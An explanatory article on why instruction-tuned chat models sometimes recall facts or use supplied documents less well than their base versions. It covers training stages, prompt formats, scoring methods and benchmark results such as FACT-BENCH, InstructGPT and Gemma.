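# Why instruction-tuned chat models can lose factual recall and context use compared with their base versions

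## What changes when a base model becomes a chat model?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Pretraining, its first and by far longest phase of training, produces a *base model*, which continues whatever text it receives. A *chat model*, also called an instruct model in papers, is the same network after *post-training*, a second phase that teaches it to respond to instructions in a conversation. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on chat models.

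Post-training makes a model much easier to use, but in several model families the chat version answers fewer factual questions from memory than its base version, or makes worse use of a document in the prompt. In other families the gap is small or absent. Researchers have proposed several causes. The test prompt may suit one version better than the other. Training on new facts may damage recall of old ones. Safety training may teach the model to decline questions it could answer, and some training may make it rely on its memory when a document contradicts that memory. Telling these causes apart requires knowing what each training stage rewards, how testers prompt each version, and how they score the answers.

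### The training stages

Most companies keep their training data secret, so the clearest view comes from an open project. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents every stage of a model family's development at the Allen Institute for AI, including the data and the intermediate versions.

Pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens, including crawled web text and academic papers. Training adjusts the network's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so as to raise

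$$\sum_t \log p(x_t \mid x_{<t}),$$

the log-probability of each actual token given the tokens before it. Nothing here rewards being helpful or being right. Facts end up in the weights anyway, because a network that has stored "Ottawa" predicts sentences about Canada's capital better than one that has not. Two shorter stages followed, one of 100 billion tokens to strengthen mathematics, code and question answering, and one to handle long documents. The first of these deliberately included instruction data. A recent base model has therefore already seen some chat-like material, and the line between "base" and "chat" is blurrier than the names suggest.

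Instruction tuning, or supervised fine-tuning, comes next. For the chat version of Olmo 3, the data were about 2.15 million prompts with reference answers, many of which other language models had written. The objective is usually still next-token prediction, now applied to the answer to a request. It rewards imitating the reference answer, including its length, its tone and any facts in it, whether or not the model had already learned those facts.

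Preference tuning uses pairs of answers to the same prompt (about 260,000 prompts for Olmo 3) and raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. In many pairs, the preferred answer came from a large model and the rejected one from a much smaller model. In others, a GPT model judged which was better. The training favors accuracy only so far as the larger model or the judge gets the facts right. It can also favor length, because larger models write longer answers and automatic judges tend to rate them higher, so Ettinger and colleagues capped the length difference at 100 tokens in the conversational part of the data. Without such a cap, preference tuning tends to produce a wordier model, which matters a good deal when someone scores its answers.

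Safety training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. In Olmo 3, it was part of the two previous stages, though people often describe it as a separate stage. Safety prompts made up about 5% of the instruction data and 10% of the preference data.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers and a checker grades them. For mathematics, the checker returns 1 if the final answer matches the reference and 0 otherwise. For instructions with precise constraints, such as a word limit, it returns 1 only if the answer meets all of them. Code has to pass tests, and another language model grades open conversation between 0 and 1. About half of the 172,000 prompts were mathematics or code. Some of the conversational prompts had reference answers, but most of the reward does not depend on whether the model can still recall the facts it could at the start.

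Post-training may not have a single effect on factual recall, which can rise at one stage and fall at the next. On PopQA, a set of short factual questions, the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 chat model scored 16.5% after instruction tuning, 20.7% after preference tuning and 14.1% after reinforcement learning. The 32-billion-parameter model's score also rose and then fell, from 23.7% to 28.5% to 25.0%. These figures compare only post-training stages, so they don't show how recall at any stage differs from the base model's.

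The order of the training steps also varies. *Limite 1B* (2026), a technical report on a small model, describes a pipeline that starts with distillation (training on a larger model's outputs), moves to preference tuning, and then alternates instruction tuning with reinforcement learning. The Olmo 3 team started instruction tuning its chat model from a version it had already tuned to write out long reasoning, rather than from the base model, because this gave better results. Comparing a released base model with a released chat model measures the combined effect of all such steps.

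### One question, two prompts

To test whether a base model has stored a fact, such as the capital of Canada, testers usually give it a *completion prompt*, an unfinished text that the model continues. The prompt is one continuous text with a few solved examples before the real question: "Question: What is the capital of France? Answer: Paris. Question: What is the capital of Japan? Answer: Tokyo. Question: What is the capital of Canada? Answer:". The most likely next word is "Ottawa".

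The solved examples show that an answer follows, that it is a single name, and that the text then moves on. Without them, as the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka points out, a base model may repeat the question, add a second one, or write both sides of a conversation. All of these are plausible continuations of something on the web, so a tester who marks them wrong learns little about whether the model knows the capital.

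A chat model normally receives the question inside a *chat template*. The software places a marker that opens the user's turn, then "What is the capital of Canada?", then usually a marker that closes the turn and, for most models, one that opens the assistant's turn. The model continues the text, perhaps with "The capital of Canada is Ottawa." Hugging Face's guide *Chat templates* stresses that a chat model still only continues a sequence of tokens. Without the marker that opens the assistant's turn, the model may continue the user's message instead of replying to it.

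The markers are conventions, and each model learns its own. Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B both descend from the base model Mistral-7B, but their developers trained them with different markers. Such models would have "drastically worse performance" with the wrong markers, according to the guide. Duplicated markers can also hurt performance. A base model, by contrast, may not have learned what a particular application's role markers mean.

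Solved examples can go into a chat template as well. According to *Chat Templates*, a manual page for lm-evaluation-harness, a program that runs benchmarks on language models, each example question becomes an earlier user turn by default, and its answer becomes an earlier assistant turn. The tester can switch this off and keep the examples together in one message. The program also changes the spacing before the answer. So the same question with five examples can reach the model as at least three different strings of tokens.

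The difference in prompt format makes the two versions hard to compare. If both get the completion prompt, the chat model is tested outside the format used in its post-training. If each gets its own format, the prompt changes along with the weights, and a difference in score could come from either. The template might also affect how much attention a model gives to a supplied document, which would further complicate tests of reading.

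### Memory, reading and conflict

"The chat model got worse at facts" can mean several things. The simplest is a loss of *closed-book recall*, the ability to answer a factual question without a document or search. The model can then rely only on its *parametric knowledge*, the facts stored in its weights. The Canada question above is a closed-book test.

*Context use* is finding and applying information in the prompt. Facts the model already knows are a poor test of it. For example, if the prompt contains an encyclopaedia entry that gives Ottawa as Canada's capital, a model could ignore the entry and still name the capital correctly. Details that the model is unlikely to have memorised are a better test.

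Now suppose that the entry names Toronto. *Context reliance* is how often a model follows the prompt in such a conflict. A higher score is not necessarily better. A firm whose assistant answers from updated price lists wants it to follow the document over outdated memory, but a reader who pastes in a page of misinformation probably doesn't want the model to follow that page. Context reliance is closer to a preference between two sources than to a skill, although poor reading of the prompt will also look like a preference for memory.

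A chat model can answer far more questions correctly with outside information than from memory. Ettinger and colleagues tested the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 chat model on part of SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions. It answered 3.3% correctly from memory and 79.2% with a search engine and a web browser. The second score reflects both how well the model searched and how well it used what it found. Access to search does not always help. On LitQA2, a test about scientific papers, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model fell from 36.0% to 29.8% when it was given a literature search tool. This is weak evidence, because the test had only 75 questions and the drop amounts to about five of them.

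### How scoring can create or hide a gap

Automatic scoring methods differ a great deal in which answers they count as correct. *Exact match* gives a point only if the whole answer equals the reference answer, usually after small clean-ups such as dropping punctuation. A *contains* score gives a point if the reference answer appears anywhere in the model's answer.

Adlakha, BehnamGhader and colleagues, in *Evaluating Correctness and Faithfulness of Instruction-Following Models for Question Answering*, a study from 2024, give an example with the pop group One Direction. The question is where the group is from, and the reference answer is "London, England". A model that writes "London, England" passes both scores. A model that writes "One Direction are from London, England" passes the contains score and gets zero on exact match. A third common score, F1, lands in between. It is the harmonic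 mean of precision (the share of the answer's words that appear in the reference, here 2 of 6) and recall (the share of the reference's words that appear in the answer, here 2 of 2):

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \tfrac{1}{3} \cdot 1}{\tfrac{1}{3} + 1} = 0.5.$$

The model loses half the credit for writing a full sentence.

Exact match often marks correct answers from instruction-tuned models as wrong. Adlakha and colleagues had people judge 1,200 answers from four such models, all to questions where the prompt included a passage with the answer. The judges accepted 961 answers, but exact match counted only 22% of those as correct. Of the 239 answers the judges rejected, exact match counted one as correct.

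Exact match is biased against chat models when they are compared with base models. A base model that has just seen several one-word answers will tend to give another, while a chat model without examples will often write a sentence. Exact match can then suggest a large loss of knowledge even when both models know the same facts. A contains score removes most of that bias but is somewhat lenient. It would accept "either Dublin or London, England", which is a guess. It would still reject "4 seasons" when the reference is "four seasons".

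Comparisons between base and chat models also depend on how a benchmark scores abstentions. A chat model may reply that it does not know, and many benchmarks count this as an error, just like a false answer. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022), which introduced OpenAI's early instruction-following model InstructGPT, shows how much the scoring matters. The paper used TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite popular misconceptions, and one of its prompts told the model to reply "I have no comment" unless it was completely certain. With that prompt, the base model, GPT-3, gave true answers 43.8% of the time, and an instruction-tuned version gave them 85.2% of the time. When an answer had to be both true and informative, so that "I have no comment" earned nothing, GPT-3 scored 24.2% and the tuned version 20.6%. The same answers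 therefore show a large gain from instruction tuning on the first measure and a small loss on the second.

### The InstructGPT regressions

Much of the worry about lost abilities began with the same paper. Ouyang and colleagues took GPT-3, with up to 175 billion parameters, and trained it in three steps. They first fine-tuned it on about 13,000 prompts with demonstrations, many of which contractors had written. Contractors then ranked four to nine answers to each of 33,000 prompts, and the researchers trained a separate reward model to predict the rankings. Finally, they used a reinforcement learning algorithm called PPO to push the language model towards answers that the reward model scored highly. The training put helpfulness first, even for potentially harmful requests, and did not yet aim to teach refusal.

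Labellers preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons. On several public benchmarks, however, reinforcement learning alone made the model worse than the GPT-3 it came from. Ouyang and colleagues called this an *alignment tax*, a loss of other abilities that comes with making a model behave as people want. They worried that a large loss would give developers a reason to leave models unaligned.

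Their remedy was to keep some pretraining going during reinforcement learning. The full objective was

$$E_{(x,y)}\left[r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi^{RL}(y \mid x)}{\pi^{SFT}(y \mid x)}\right] + \gamma \, E_{x \sim \text{pretrain}}\left[\log \pi^{RL}(x)\right].$$

Here $r(x,y)$ is the reward for answer $y$ to prompt $x$. The $\beta$ term penalises the model $\pi^{RL}$ for drifting from $\pi^{SFT}$, the supervised model where reinforcement learning started. The last term is ordinary next-token prediction on pretraining text, with a weight $\gamma$ of 27.8. The team used eight pretraining examples for every answer in the reinforcement learning.

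The scores below are for the largest models, with solved examples in the prompt.

| Benchmark | GPT-3 | Demonstrations only | Reinforcement learning | With pretraining mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2, questions on a passage (F1) | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP, reasoning over a passage (F1) | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| QuAC, conversation about a passage (F1) | 45.4 | 48.8 | 36.0 | 47.0 |
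| French to English translation (BLEU) | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag, common-sense completion (% correct) | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

Mixing in pretraining text recovered most, but not all, of the performance lost during reinforcement learning. Without solved examples in the prompt, the SQuADv2 score fell from 64.3 to 43.7 and recovered only to 59.9, while DROP barely recovered. Strengthening the drift penalty was a simpler remedy, but on a model with 1.3 billion parameters, raising $\beta$ to 100 times its default did not restore the scores and sharply reduced the reward. Keeping the model close to an earlier version apparently could not replace continued training on pretraining text. Later developers have found other ways to limit these losses.

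Some of the fall on the three passage benchmarks could be a change of style, because F1 drops when a correct answer grows longer. HellaSwag doesn't have this problem, because it compares the probabilities the model gives to fixed endings instead of scoring text the model writes. The model lost 3 points on HellaSwag and 18 on SQuADv2. The two tasks differ in other ways, so this comparison doesn't show how much of the 18-point loss was style, but it is a reason not to treat the whole loss as lost ability.

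The regressions were also mostly in reading comprehension, translation and common sense. TruthfulQA is the paper's closest benchmark to closed-book question answering, and the largest InstructGPT model did better on it than GPT-3. The original alignment tax is therefore evidence about context use much more than about forgotten facts.

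## How do base and chat versions compare on factual benchmarks?

The InstructGPT results covered one company's models and mostly tested reading. Yuan, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Holistic Evaluation of LLMs on Factual Knowledge Recall*, tested closed-book recall in 31 models from 10 families. They concluded that base models "consistently outperform" their instruction-tuned versions. In their data, this holds almost without exception when the prompt contains six or ten solved examples, but much less consistently with one or none. Developers' later reports show large losses in some models and none in others.

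### How FACT-BENCH works

Yuan and colleagues built their benchmark, FACT-BENCH, from Wikidata, a public database that stores facts as triplets of a subject, a property and an object. One example is (Dan Wickline, place of birth, "Norwalk, California"). They had Claude, Anthropic's chat model, turn each triplet into a question with the object as its only right answer. For this triplet, "What city and state was Dan Wickline born in?" works better than "Where was Dan Wickline born?", which could also be answered correctly with "California". The team kept only triplets whose subject has a Wikipedia article containing the object, because every model had very probably seen Wikipedia in pretraining.

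The 20,000 questions cover 20 domains and 134 properties, and the answers are names, dates or numbers. Half the questions are about subjects in the most-viewed quarter of their domain, and half are about subjects in the least-viewed quarter. The team reserved 5,000 questions for training and 15,000 for testing. They checked 2,000 of the test questions by hand and replaced 201 that were ambiguous or lacked support in Wikipedia. That error rate suggests about a tenth of the full test set is faulty, so even a perfect model would score around 90% on it. The main results come from the corrected set of 2,000.

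Every model received the same completion prompt, with an instruction to answer briefly, then zero, one, six or ten solved examples, then the question. The 31 models include 11 pairs of a base model and a tuned version. The table below gives their scores with ten examples, as a percentage of questions. The last two columns give the tuned score minus the base score.

| Base model | Tuned version | Base, exact match | Tuned, exact match | Difference, exact match | Difference, contains |
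|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | Vicuna-7B | 35.05 | 31.00 | −4.05 | −2.10 |
| LLaMA-13B | Vicuna-13B | 41.20 | 38.40 | −2.80 | −1.80 |
| LLaMA-33B | Vicuna-33B | 48.90 | 44.00 | −4.90 | −3.05 |
| Falcon-7B | Falcon-7B-instruct | 30.45 | 22.45 | −8.00 | −7.05 |
| Falcon-40B | Falcon-40B-instruct | 42.25 | 40.00 | −2.25 | −1.95 |
| Falcon-180B | Falcon-180B-chat | 53.45 | 49.30 | −4.15 | −3.40 |
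| MPT-7B | MPT-7B-instruct | 30.45 | 27.85 | −2.60 | −1.95 |
| MPT-30B | MPT-30B-instruct | 36.05 | 31.50 | −4.55 | −3.90 |
| Mistral-7B | Mistral-7B-instruct | 40.75 | 27.20 | −13.55 | −11.85 |
| BLOOM-7.1B | BLOOMZ-7.1B | 18.15 | 15.20 | −2.95 | −2.05 |
| UL2 (20B) | FLAN-UL2 (20B) | 23.50 | 23.90 | +0.40 | −0.05 |

The base model scored higher on exact match in ten of the eleven comparisons, and the median loss from tuning was about 4 points. The median loss was about 2 points on the contains score, which also credits wordy answers that include the correct one. So roughly half of the typical gap came from wordier answers, even though the prompt included ten short answers as examples. For Mistral-7B and Falcon-7B, though, nearly all of the loss remained on the contains score.

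On 2,000 questions, chance can move a score near 40% by about two points up or down, so a small gap in any one pair is weak evidence. But the base model scored higher in ten of the eleven pairs, which is unlikely to happen by chance. Yuan and colleagues also tested nine of the pairs on the full 15,000 questions, and the base model scored higher in all nine.

Model size doesn't explain why some chat models lost more factual recall than others. In the Falcon family, the smallest model lost the most and the middle one lost the least. Mistral-7B lost five times as much as MPT-7B, though the two are about the same size. How a developer tuned the model probably matters more, but the FACT-BENCH results can't show which part of the tuning was responsible.

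### Where the tuned version scored higher

Without solved examples in the prompt, tuned models beat their base versions on exact match in six of the eleven pairs: the three Vicuna models, BLOOMZ, FLAN-UL2 and (by two questions) MPT-7B-instruct. These wins mean little, because a base model given no examples tends to write more than the answer. UL2 scored 3.40% on exact match but 23.55% when the same responses only had to contain the correct answer.

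The contains score is the fairer measure here, and Yuan and colleagues wrote that it showed base models ahead when the prompt contained no examples, too. In their table, the base model led in seven of the eleven pairs. Among the other four, Falcon-40B-instruct beat its base by 40.25% to 30.90%, and FLAN-UL2 beat its base by 25.20% to 23.55%. MPT-7B-instruct and Mistral-7B-instruct each won by a single question.

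One solved example raised the base Falcon-40B's score from 30.90% to 40.50%, nearly matching the tuned version's 40.75%. A single example can't teach a model thousands of unrelated facts, so the base model must already have contained them but failed to produce them without the example.

Testing without examples can hide a loss from tuning. The base and tuned versions of Mistral-7B tied without examples, but with one example, the base model rose to 39.80% on the contains score while the tuned version stayed at 30.05%.

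With one example, three tuned models still led their base versions on the contains score, all by less than a point: FLAN-UL2, Falcon-40B-instruct and Vicuna-13B. On exact match, FLAN-UL2 led by 0.60 points and Vicuna-13B tied. With six examples, no tuned model led on either measure. With ten, only FLAN-UL2 led, by 0.40 points, or eight questions, on exact match. That lead is probably noise, because the base model UL2 scored higher on the full test set, 21.85% to 21.03%.

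Tuned models have a clearer advantage on *ListQA* (2026), a newer benchmark of factual questions whose answers are lists. Instruction tuning substantially raised the scores of all three models compared, even though the base models got solved examples and the tuned models got only the instruction. Another language model graded the answers, and the base models more often mixed bullets and sub-bullets inconsistently, so part of the advantage may come from tidier lists. The result is still evidence against a general rule that tuning hurts recall.

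### What developers' own reports show

Developers seldom publish results from the same recall test for both the base and chat versions of a model. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) gives scores on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, only for the base models, and scores on SimpleQA only for the chat models. The largest base model scores 85.5% on TriviaQA and its chat version scores 10.0% on SimpleQA, mainly because SimpleQA is far harder.

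The report allows three comparisons between base and tuned models, for two generations of the Gemma family. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. MMLU-Pro is a harder version with more answer options and questions that require more reasoning. ECLeKTic is a closed-book test that asks in one language about facts that Wikipedia covers only in another. Each cell gives the base score, then the tuned score.

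| Model | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | ECLeKTic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 52.2 → 56.1 | 22.2 → 15.6 | 8.3 → 5.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 71.2 → 71.3 | 43.7 → 46.8 | 14.0 → 11.8 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 75.2 → 76.2 | 49.4 → 56.9 | 17.1 → 17.6 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 59.6 → 58.1 | 29.2 → 43.6 | 11.0 → 4.6 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 74.5 → 71.9 | 45.3 → 60.6 | 17.2 → 10.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 78.6 → 76.9 | 52.2 → 67.5 | 24.4 → 16.7 |

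The tuned version scored higher than the base version on MMLU at every size of Gemma 2 and lower at every size of Gemma 3. On ECLeKTic, the 27-billion-parameter base model improved by 7.3 points from Gemma 2 to Gemma 3, but the tuned model got slightly worse, so post-training erased the whole gain from better pretraining. *The Instruction Tax on Factual Recall* (Khalil and Mourad, 2026) also found the base version ahead in all four pairs tested, and by much more in Gemma 3 than in Gemma 2.

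Some of this fall may not reflect lost knowledge. Google DeepMind evaluated the base and tuned versions separately, each with its own settings. On MMLU-Pro, for instance, the prompts for the base models included five solved examples, while those for the tuned models included none. The post-training data also included examples of hedging and refusal, meant to reduce false answers, so the tuned models may have declined some questions. ECLeKTic measures transfer between languages as well as recall.

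Ettinger and colleagues also made a "Think" version of Olmo 3, which writes out its reasoning before it answers. Its PopQA score rose and then fell during post-training, as the chat model's did. The 32-billion-parameter model, which has no base score for comparison, scored 33.1% after instruction tuning, 37.0% after preference tuning and 31.9% after reinforcement learning. When the team later extended the reinforcement learning from 750 to 2,300 steps, PopQA fell to 30.9% while MMLU rose from 85.4% to 86.4%. PopQA scores varied by only about 0.16 points between repeated runs, so even the one-point drop is unlikely to be sampling noise.

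Reinforcement learning does not always lower recall. In *Tülu 3*, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) post-trained Meta's Llama 3.1 base models with an open recipe. The 405-billion-parameter model's PopQA score barely changed between stages, from 55.7% after instruction tuning to 55.4% after preference tuning and 55.5% after reinforcement learning.

The Tülu 3 paper compares its models with Meta's own chat versions of the same base models. On PopQA, which tests free recall of facts, Tülu 3 scored 29.1% at 8 billion parameters and Meta's version scored 20.2%. Both started from identical weights, so pretraining can't account for the 8.9-point gap. Whatever the base model would have scored, at least one of the two post-training recipes moved the score by more than 4 points. At 70 billion parameters the two were nearly tied, at 46.5% and 46.4%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, Meta's version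 scored higher at all three sizes, including 8 billion parameters, where Tülu 3 did better on PopQA.

*Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* (Munjal, Christophe and colleagues, 2026) covers newer and larger models, comparing eight base models of up to a trillion parameters with their tuned versions. Its tests cover mathematics and clinical calculation rather than factual recall. On MedCalc, the clinical test, the base model scored higher in six of the eight pairs with no solved examples in the prompt. The tuned version scored higher for Qwen3-8B (56.8% against 52.1%) and DeepSeek-V3.1 (65.8% against 63.0%). On Math-500, a mathematics benchmark, tuning raised the score of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model from 29.0% to 67.2%.

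This is weak evidence about tuning and even weaker evidence about recall. Each model had 20 attempts at a question and needed only one to be correct. The base models generated their attempts by branching over different first tokens, while the tuned models sampled at random, and that difference alone could produce a gap. The 3-billion-parameter Llama and SmolLM base models also have identical MedCalc scores in six of seven categories, which looks like an error in the table. The size of the gap also depended on the grading program. On Math-500, Qwen3-14B's base version led by 10.8 points with one grader and by 0.8 with another.

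### Why multiple-choice scores can rise while free recall falls

To answer a free question $q$, a model must produce the right answer out of everything it could write. If it always gives its most probable answer, it answers

$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_{a} \; p(a \mid q).$$

On a four-option question it only has to rank the options:

$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_{a \in \{A,B,C,D\}} \; p(a \mid q, \text{options}).$$

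Suppose the base model gives Norwalk, Dan Wickline's birthplace, a probability of 30% and Los Angeles 25%, and post-training changes these to 22% and 28% (the numbers are invented). The model's most likely answer to an open question changes from right to wrong. If a multiple-choice test offers Norwalk, Fresno, Boston and Tampa, both versions will probably pick Norwalk because Los Angeles is not an option. A modest weakening of a fact can therefore lower a model's score on open questions without changing its multiple-choice score.

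Guessing also shrinks any loss. If a model knows a fraction $k$ of the answers and picks at random among four options for the rest, its expected score is

$$k + \frac{1-k}{4} = 0.25 + 0.75k,$$

so a 10-point loss of knowledge lowers the score by only 7.5 points. In practice a model can often rule out an option or two, which hides more of the loss.

Post-training improves other skills that help on exams like MMLU. Many of the questions need a calculation or several steps of reasoning, and a tuned model is better at following the instruction to choose one option. Written reasoning helps with a physics problem, but it's much less likely to help a model recall the birthplace of a little-known writer. Gemma 3 27B gained 15.3 points on MMLU-Pro and lost 7.7 on ECLeKTic. In the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 chat model, the reinforcement learning that lowered the PopQA score left MMLU unchanged at 69.1%.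 The two kinds of score can also rise together, as they did during the preference tuning just before that stage.

Whether a chat model scores above or below its base model on MMLU can depend on the test settings. In *Fixing It in Post* (2025), the Llama 3.1 8B base model scored 65.0% with five solved examples, and six tuned versions scored between 62.1% and 63.9%. The lowest of the six was trained on Tülu 3's instruction and preference data. Yet the finished Tülu 3 8B scored 68.2% in Lambert and colleagues' test, where the prompt included no solved examples and the model wrote out its reasoning before answering. The written reasoning probably accounts for much of the difference, though the finished model had also been through reinforcement learning and the testing software may have differed. Written reasoning may also partly explain the MMLU gains of the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3. The base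 model scored 76.2%, the chat model 80.9% and the Think model 86.4%, and both post-trained versions wrote out their reasoning in that test.

Which of two base models scores higher can depend on whether the test uses multiple choice or free recall. Ettinger and colleagues tested base models in both formats on Natural Questions, a set of questions from Google searches. Seed 36B scored higher than Gemma 2 27B with answer options (81.4% to 74.5%) but lower without them (30.7% to 47.1%). Differences in answer style could explain some of that reversal. Either way, a steady score on MMLU, which is multiple choice, is poor evidence that a chat model has kept its base model's recall.

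### Why nobody outside can test the leading closed models

GPT-4 had the highest score on FACT-BENCH, 65.90% exact match with ten examples in the prompt. Yuan and colleagues could not tell whether post-training had raised or lowered that score, because OpenAI has not released GPT-4's base version. The companies behind the leading closed models offer the public only post-trained versions, and outside testers can't undo the training by changing the prompt. Ouyang and colleagues could compare GPT-3 with InstructGPT because they worked at OpenAI and had both.

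GPT-4 and another company's base model differ in size and pretraining data as well as in post-training, so comparing them wouldn't isolate the effect of post-training. A closed chat model can beat every open base model and still recall less than its own base version. Munjal and colleagues therefore studied only models with public weights.

Some models with public weights have no public base version. Ettinger and colleagues note that this is true of Qwen 3 32B, one of the strongest open models of its size at the time. Versions from intermediate training stages are released even less often. Of the six open model families in *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026), only OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3, offers the base model and the versions after instruction tuning, preference tuning and full post-training at the same size.

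The results for open models don't support a confident guess about closed ones. Falcon-180B lost about 4 points, so a large model can still decline, but the 405-billion-parameter Tülu 3 held steady across post-training stages. Google DeepMind's two Gemma generations differ sharply from each other, and a closed model's post-training may resemble neither generation's.

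## Does the gap remain when both versions get the same prompt?

FACT-BENCH used the same completion prompt for base and tuned models, but a chat model may still lose points on facts it could recall with a different prompt, because a completion prompt looks unlike anything in its post-training.

Sometimes the prompt format accounts for nearly all of a measured loss. In *The Price of Format*, Yun, An and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the base model Llama 3.2 3B on Tülu 3's instruction data and tested the tuned model with and without the chat template. On WebQuestions, a set of factual questions, the base model scored 9.2%, while the tuned model scored 3.5% with the template and 8.9% without it. On MMLU, removing the template recovered almost nothing. The base model scored 54.1%, and the tuned model scored 48.7% with the template and 48.8% without it. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems,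 removing the template cut the tuned model's score from 39.4% to 23.9%. This is one small model that did badly on WebQuestions in every format, so the size of the effect may differ in other models.

There may be no neutral prompt format for comparing the two versions. According to *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026), models partly store the same fact separately for different tasks, so the facts a model can recall depend on how the question is phrased. A practical test is to compare both versions in several formats and check whether the gap remains in all of them.

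### A test with no question in it

In *Towards Reliable Latent Knowledge Estimation in LLMs*, Khan, Wu and colleagues (2025) replaced the question with a list of subjects and objects that share a relation, followed by the subject of interest, as in "Feynman 1918 Heisenberg 1901 Einstein". A model that picks up the pattern and knows the fact will continue with 1879. The actual prompts contain 50 such pairs, with no instruction and nothing that identifies the numbers as birth years.

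The model doesn't have to write an answer either. For each fact there are 100 options: the right object and 99 others from the same relation, such as other people's birth dates. The program computes the probability of each option $y$ after the list $\sigma$, token by token:

$$P(y \mid \sigma) = \prod_{i=1}^{|y|} P(y_i \mid y_{<i}, \sigma).$$

The model gets credit if the right object has the highest probability. Random guessing would score 1%. Refusals, wordy answers and random sampling can't affect this score, because the model never writes anything.

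Khan and colleagues compared 13 tuned models with their base versions on 20,000 facts covering 50 relations. The tuned version scored lower in 12 of the 13 pairs. The exception was a tuned version of Mixtral 8x7B, which scored 83.5% against its base's 83.2%. The median loss was 4.3 points, but Llama 2 70B fell from 84.6% to 73.9% and Gemma 7B from 74.9% to 51.1%. Mistral-7B's instruct version scored 15.4 points below its base, while OpenHermes 2.5, a different tuning of the same base, scored only 4.3 points below. FACT-BENCH, a very different test, also found its largest loss in Mistral-7B's instruct version.

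To see whether the tuned models had learned new facts, Khan and colleagues computed an overlap measure,

$$\eta = \frac{|K_1 \cap K_2|}{|K_1|},$$

where $K_1$ and $K_2$ are the sets of facts that two models get right. It ranged from 56% to 93% across the pairs, and they concluded that most of what a tuned model knows was already in its base version.

The conclusion is probably right, but $\eta$ seems to be the share of the base model's correct facts that the tuned version also gets right, rather than the share of the tuned version's correct facts that the base also gets right. For Gemma 7B, $\eta$ is 56%, while the base model gets 75% of all facts right. Under the second reading, the base would do worse on facts its tuned version knows than on facts in general, which is implausible. Under the first, about 42% of all facts are correct in both versions (0.56 × 0.75). The tuned version gets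 51% right, so the base also gets about four-fifths of those facts right. The same estimate for the other pairs gives between 79% and 98%.

On this reading, a model's total score can barely change even when the set of facts it gets right changes a lot. Vicuna-7B scored 69.3% and its base, LLaMA-7B, scored 69.9%. Yet Vicuna kept only about 78% of the facts its base got right, so it must have lost roughly 15% of all the facts tested and gained nearly as many others. Many of these changes may be close calls between two options, where a slight shift in probability changes which one the model picks.

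The method's main weakness is that the model has to infer the relation from the list. Khan and colleagues used 200 Nobel laureates and their birth years to test how much this matters. Replacing 40 of the pairs with invented people barely affected the probabilities of the other answers, but giving 40 real laureates false birth years lowered those probabilities sharply. A model's score therefore depends on how it learns from examples as well as on the facts it has stored. If post-training makes a model worse at continuing bare lists, its score will fall even if it has kept every fact. The list removes the question, but it is still a kind of completion prompt and looks nothing like a conversation.

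### The "instruction tax" probe

Khalil and Mourad tested the tuned models in both formats while choosing a model for a contest. AKBC (2026), a workshop on building knowledge bases automatically, asked entrants to fill in facts from a model's memory, with no search, no further training and at most 32 billion parameters in total. The six relations were the area of a place, the capacity of a venue, a country's land neighbours, the winners of an award, the exchanges that list a company's shares, and the city where a person died. Numerical answers had to be within 5% of the reference.

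Before building their system, Khalil and Mourad ran a quick test called a knowledge probe. They asked each model for the known areas of places and the known capacities of venues, using several wordings for each number, such as "The area of X is" and "X covers an area of". They drew 8 to 12 random samples of each answer and computed two scores. The *voted* score is the share of facts for which the most frequent answer is right. The *ceiling* is the share for which at least one sample is right, which is the highest score any method of choosing among the samples could achieve. The scores below are for 100 areas.

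| Model | Base, completion prompt | Tuned, chat prompt | Tuned, completion prompt | Ceiling, base → tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 88% | 59% | 58% | 95% → 69% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 72% | 37% | 32% | 84% → 47% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 72% | 64% | 64% | 82% → 77% |
| Mistral-Nemo (12B) | 71% | 63% | 66% | 90% → 87% |

The first three columns show voted scores. These are slightly too high for both base and tuned versions, because Khalil and Mourad chose each version's best wording on the same 100 facts they used to score it.

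With the same prompt, the tuned version of Gemma 3 27B scored 30 points lower than the base version. Switching the tuned model to the chat format it was trained on changed its score by only one point, so an unfamiliar format can't explain much of the gap. The gaps of 5 to 8 points in Gemma 2 27B and Mistral-Nemo are much weaker evidence, because chance alone could produce a difference of that size on 100 facts.

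### How the full system votes

The contest system uses completion prompts. For areas, the prompt gives five solved examples, such as "The total area of Lake Victoria is 68800 square kilometres", followed by a line that stops before the number. The examples run from small areas to large ones so that the prompt doesn't suggest a particular size. The model completes the last line 64 times, and the system takes a vote among the answers.

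Counting identical numbers would work badly, because a model that roughly knows an area will give slightly different figures each time. So for each sampled value $c$, the system collects all samples within 5% of it,

$$C(c) = \{v_i : |v_i - c| \le 0.05\,c\},$$

and answers with the median of the largest group.

In an invented example, a lake covers 536 square kilometres and eight samples are 500, 520, 530, 540, 900, 900, 1,400 and 2,000. The most common exact figure is 900, which is wrong. The group around 520 covers 494 to 546 and has four members (500, 520, 530 and 540), while no group around another value has more than three. The median of those four is 525, which is within 5% of 536, so the system scores a point. The fact would also count towards the ceiling, because 520, 530 and 540 are each close enough on their own.

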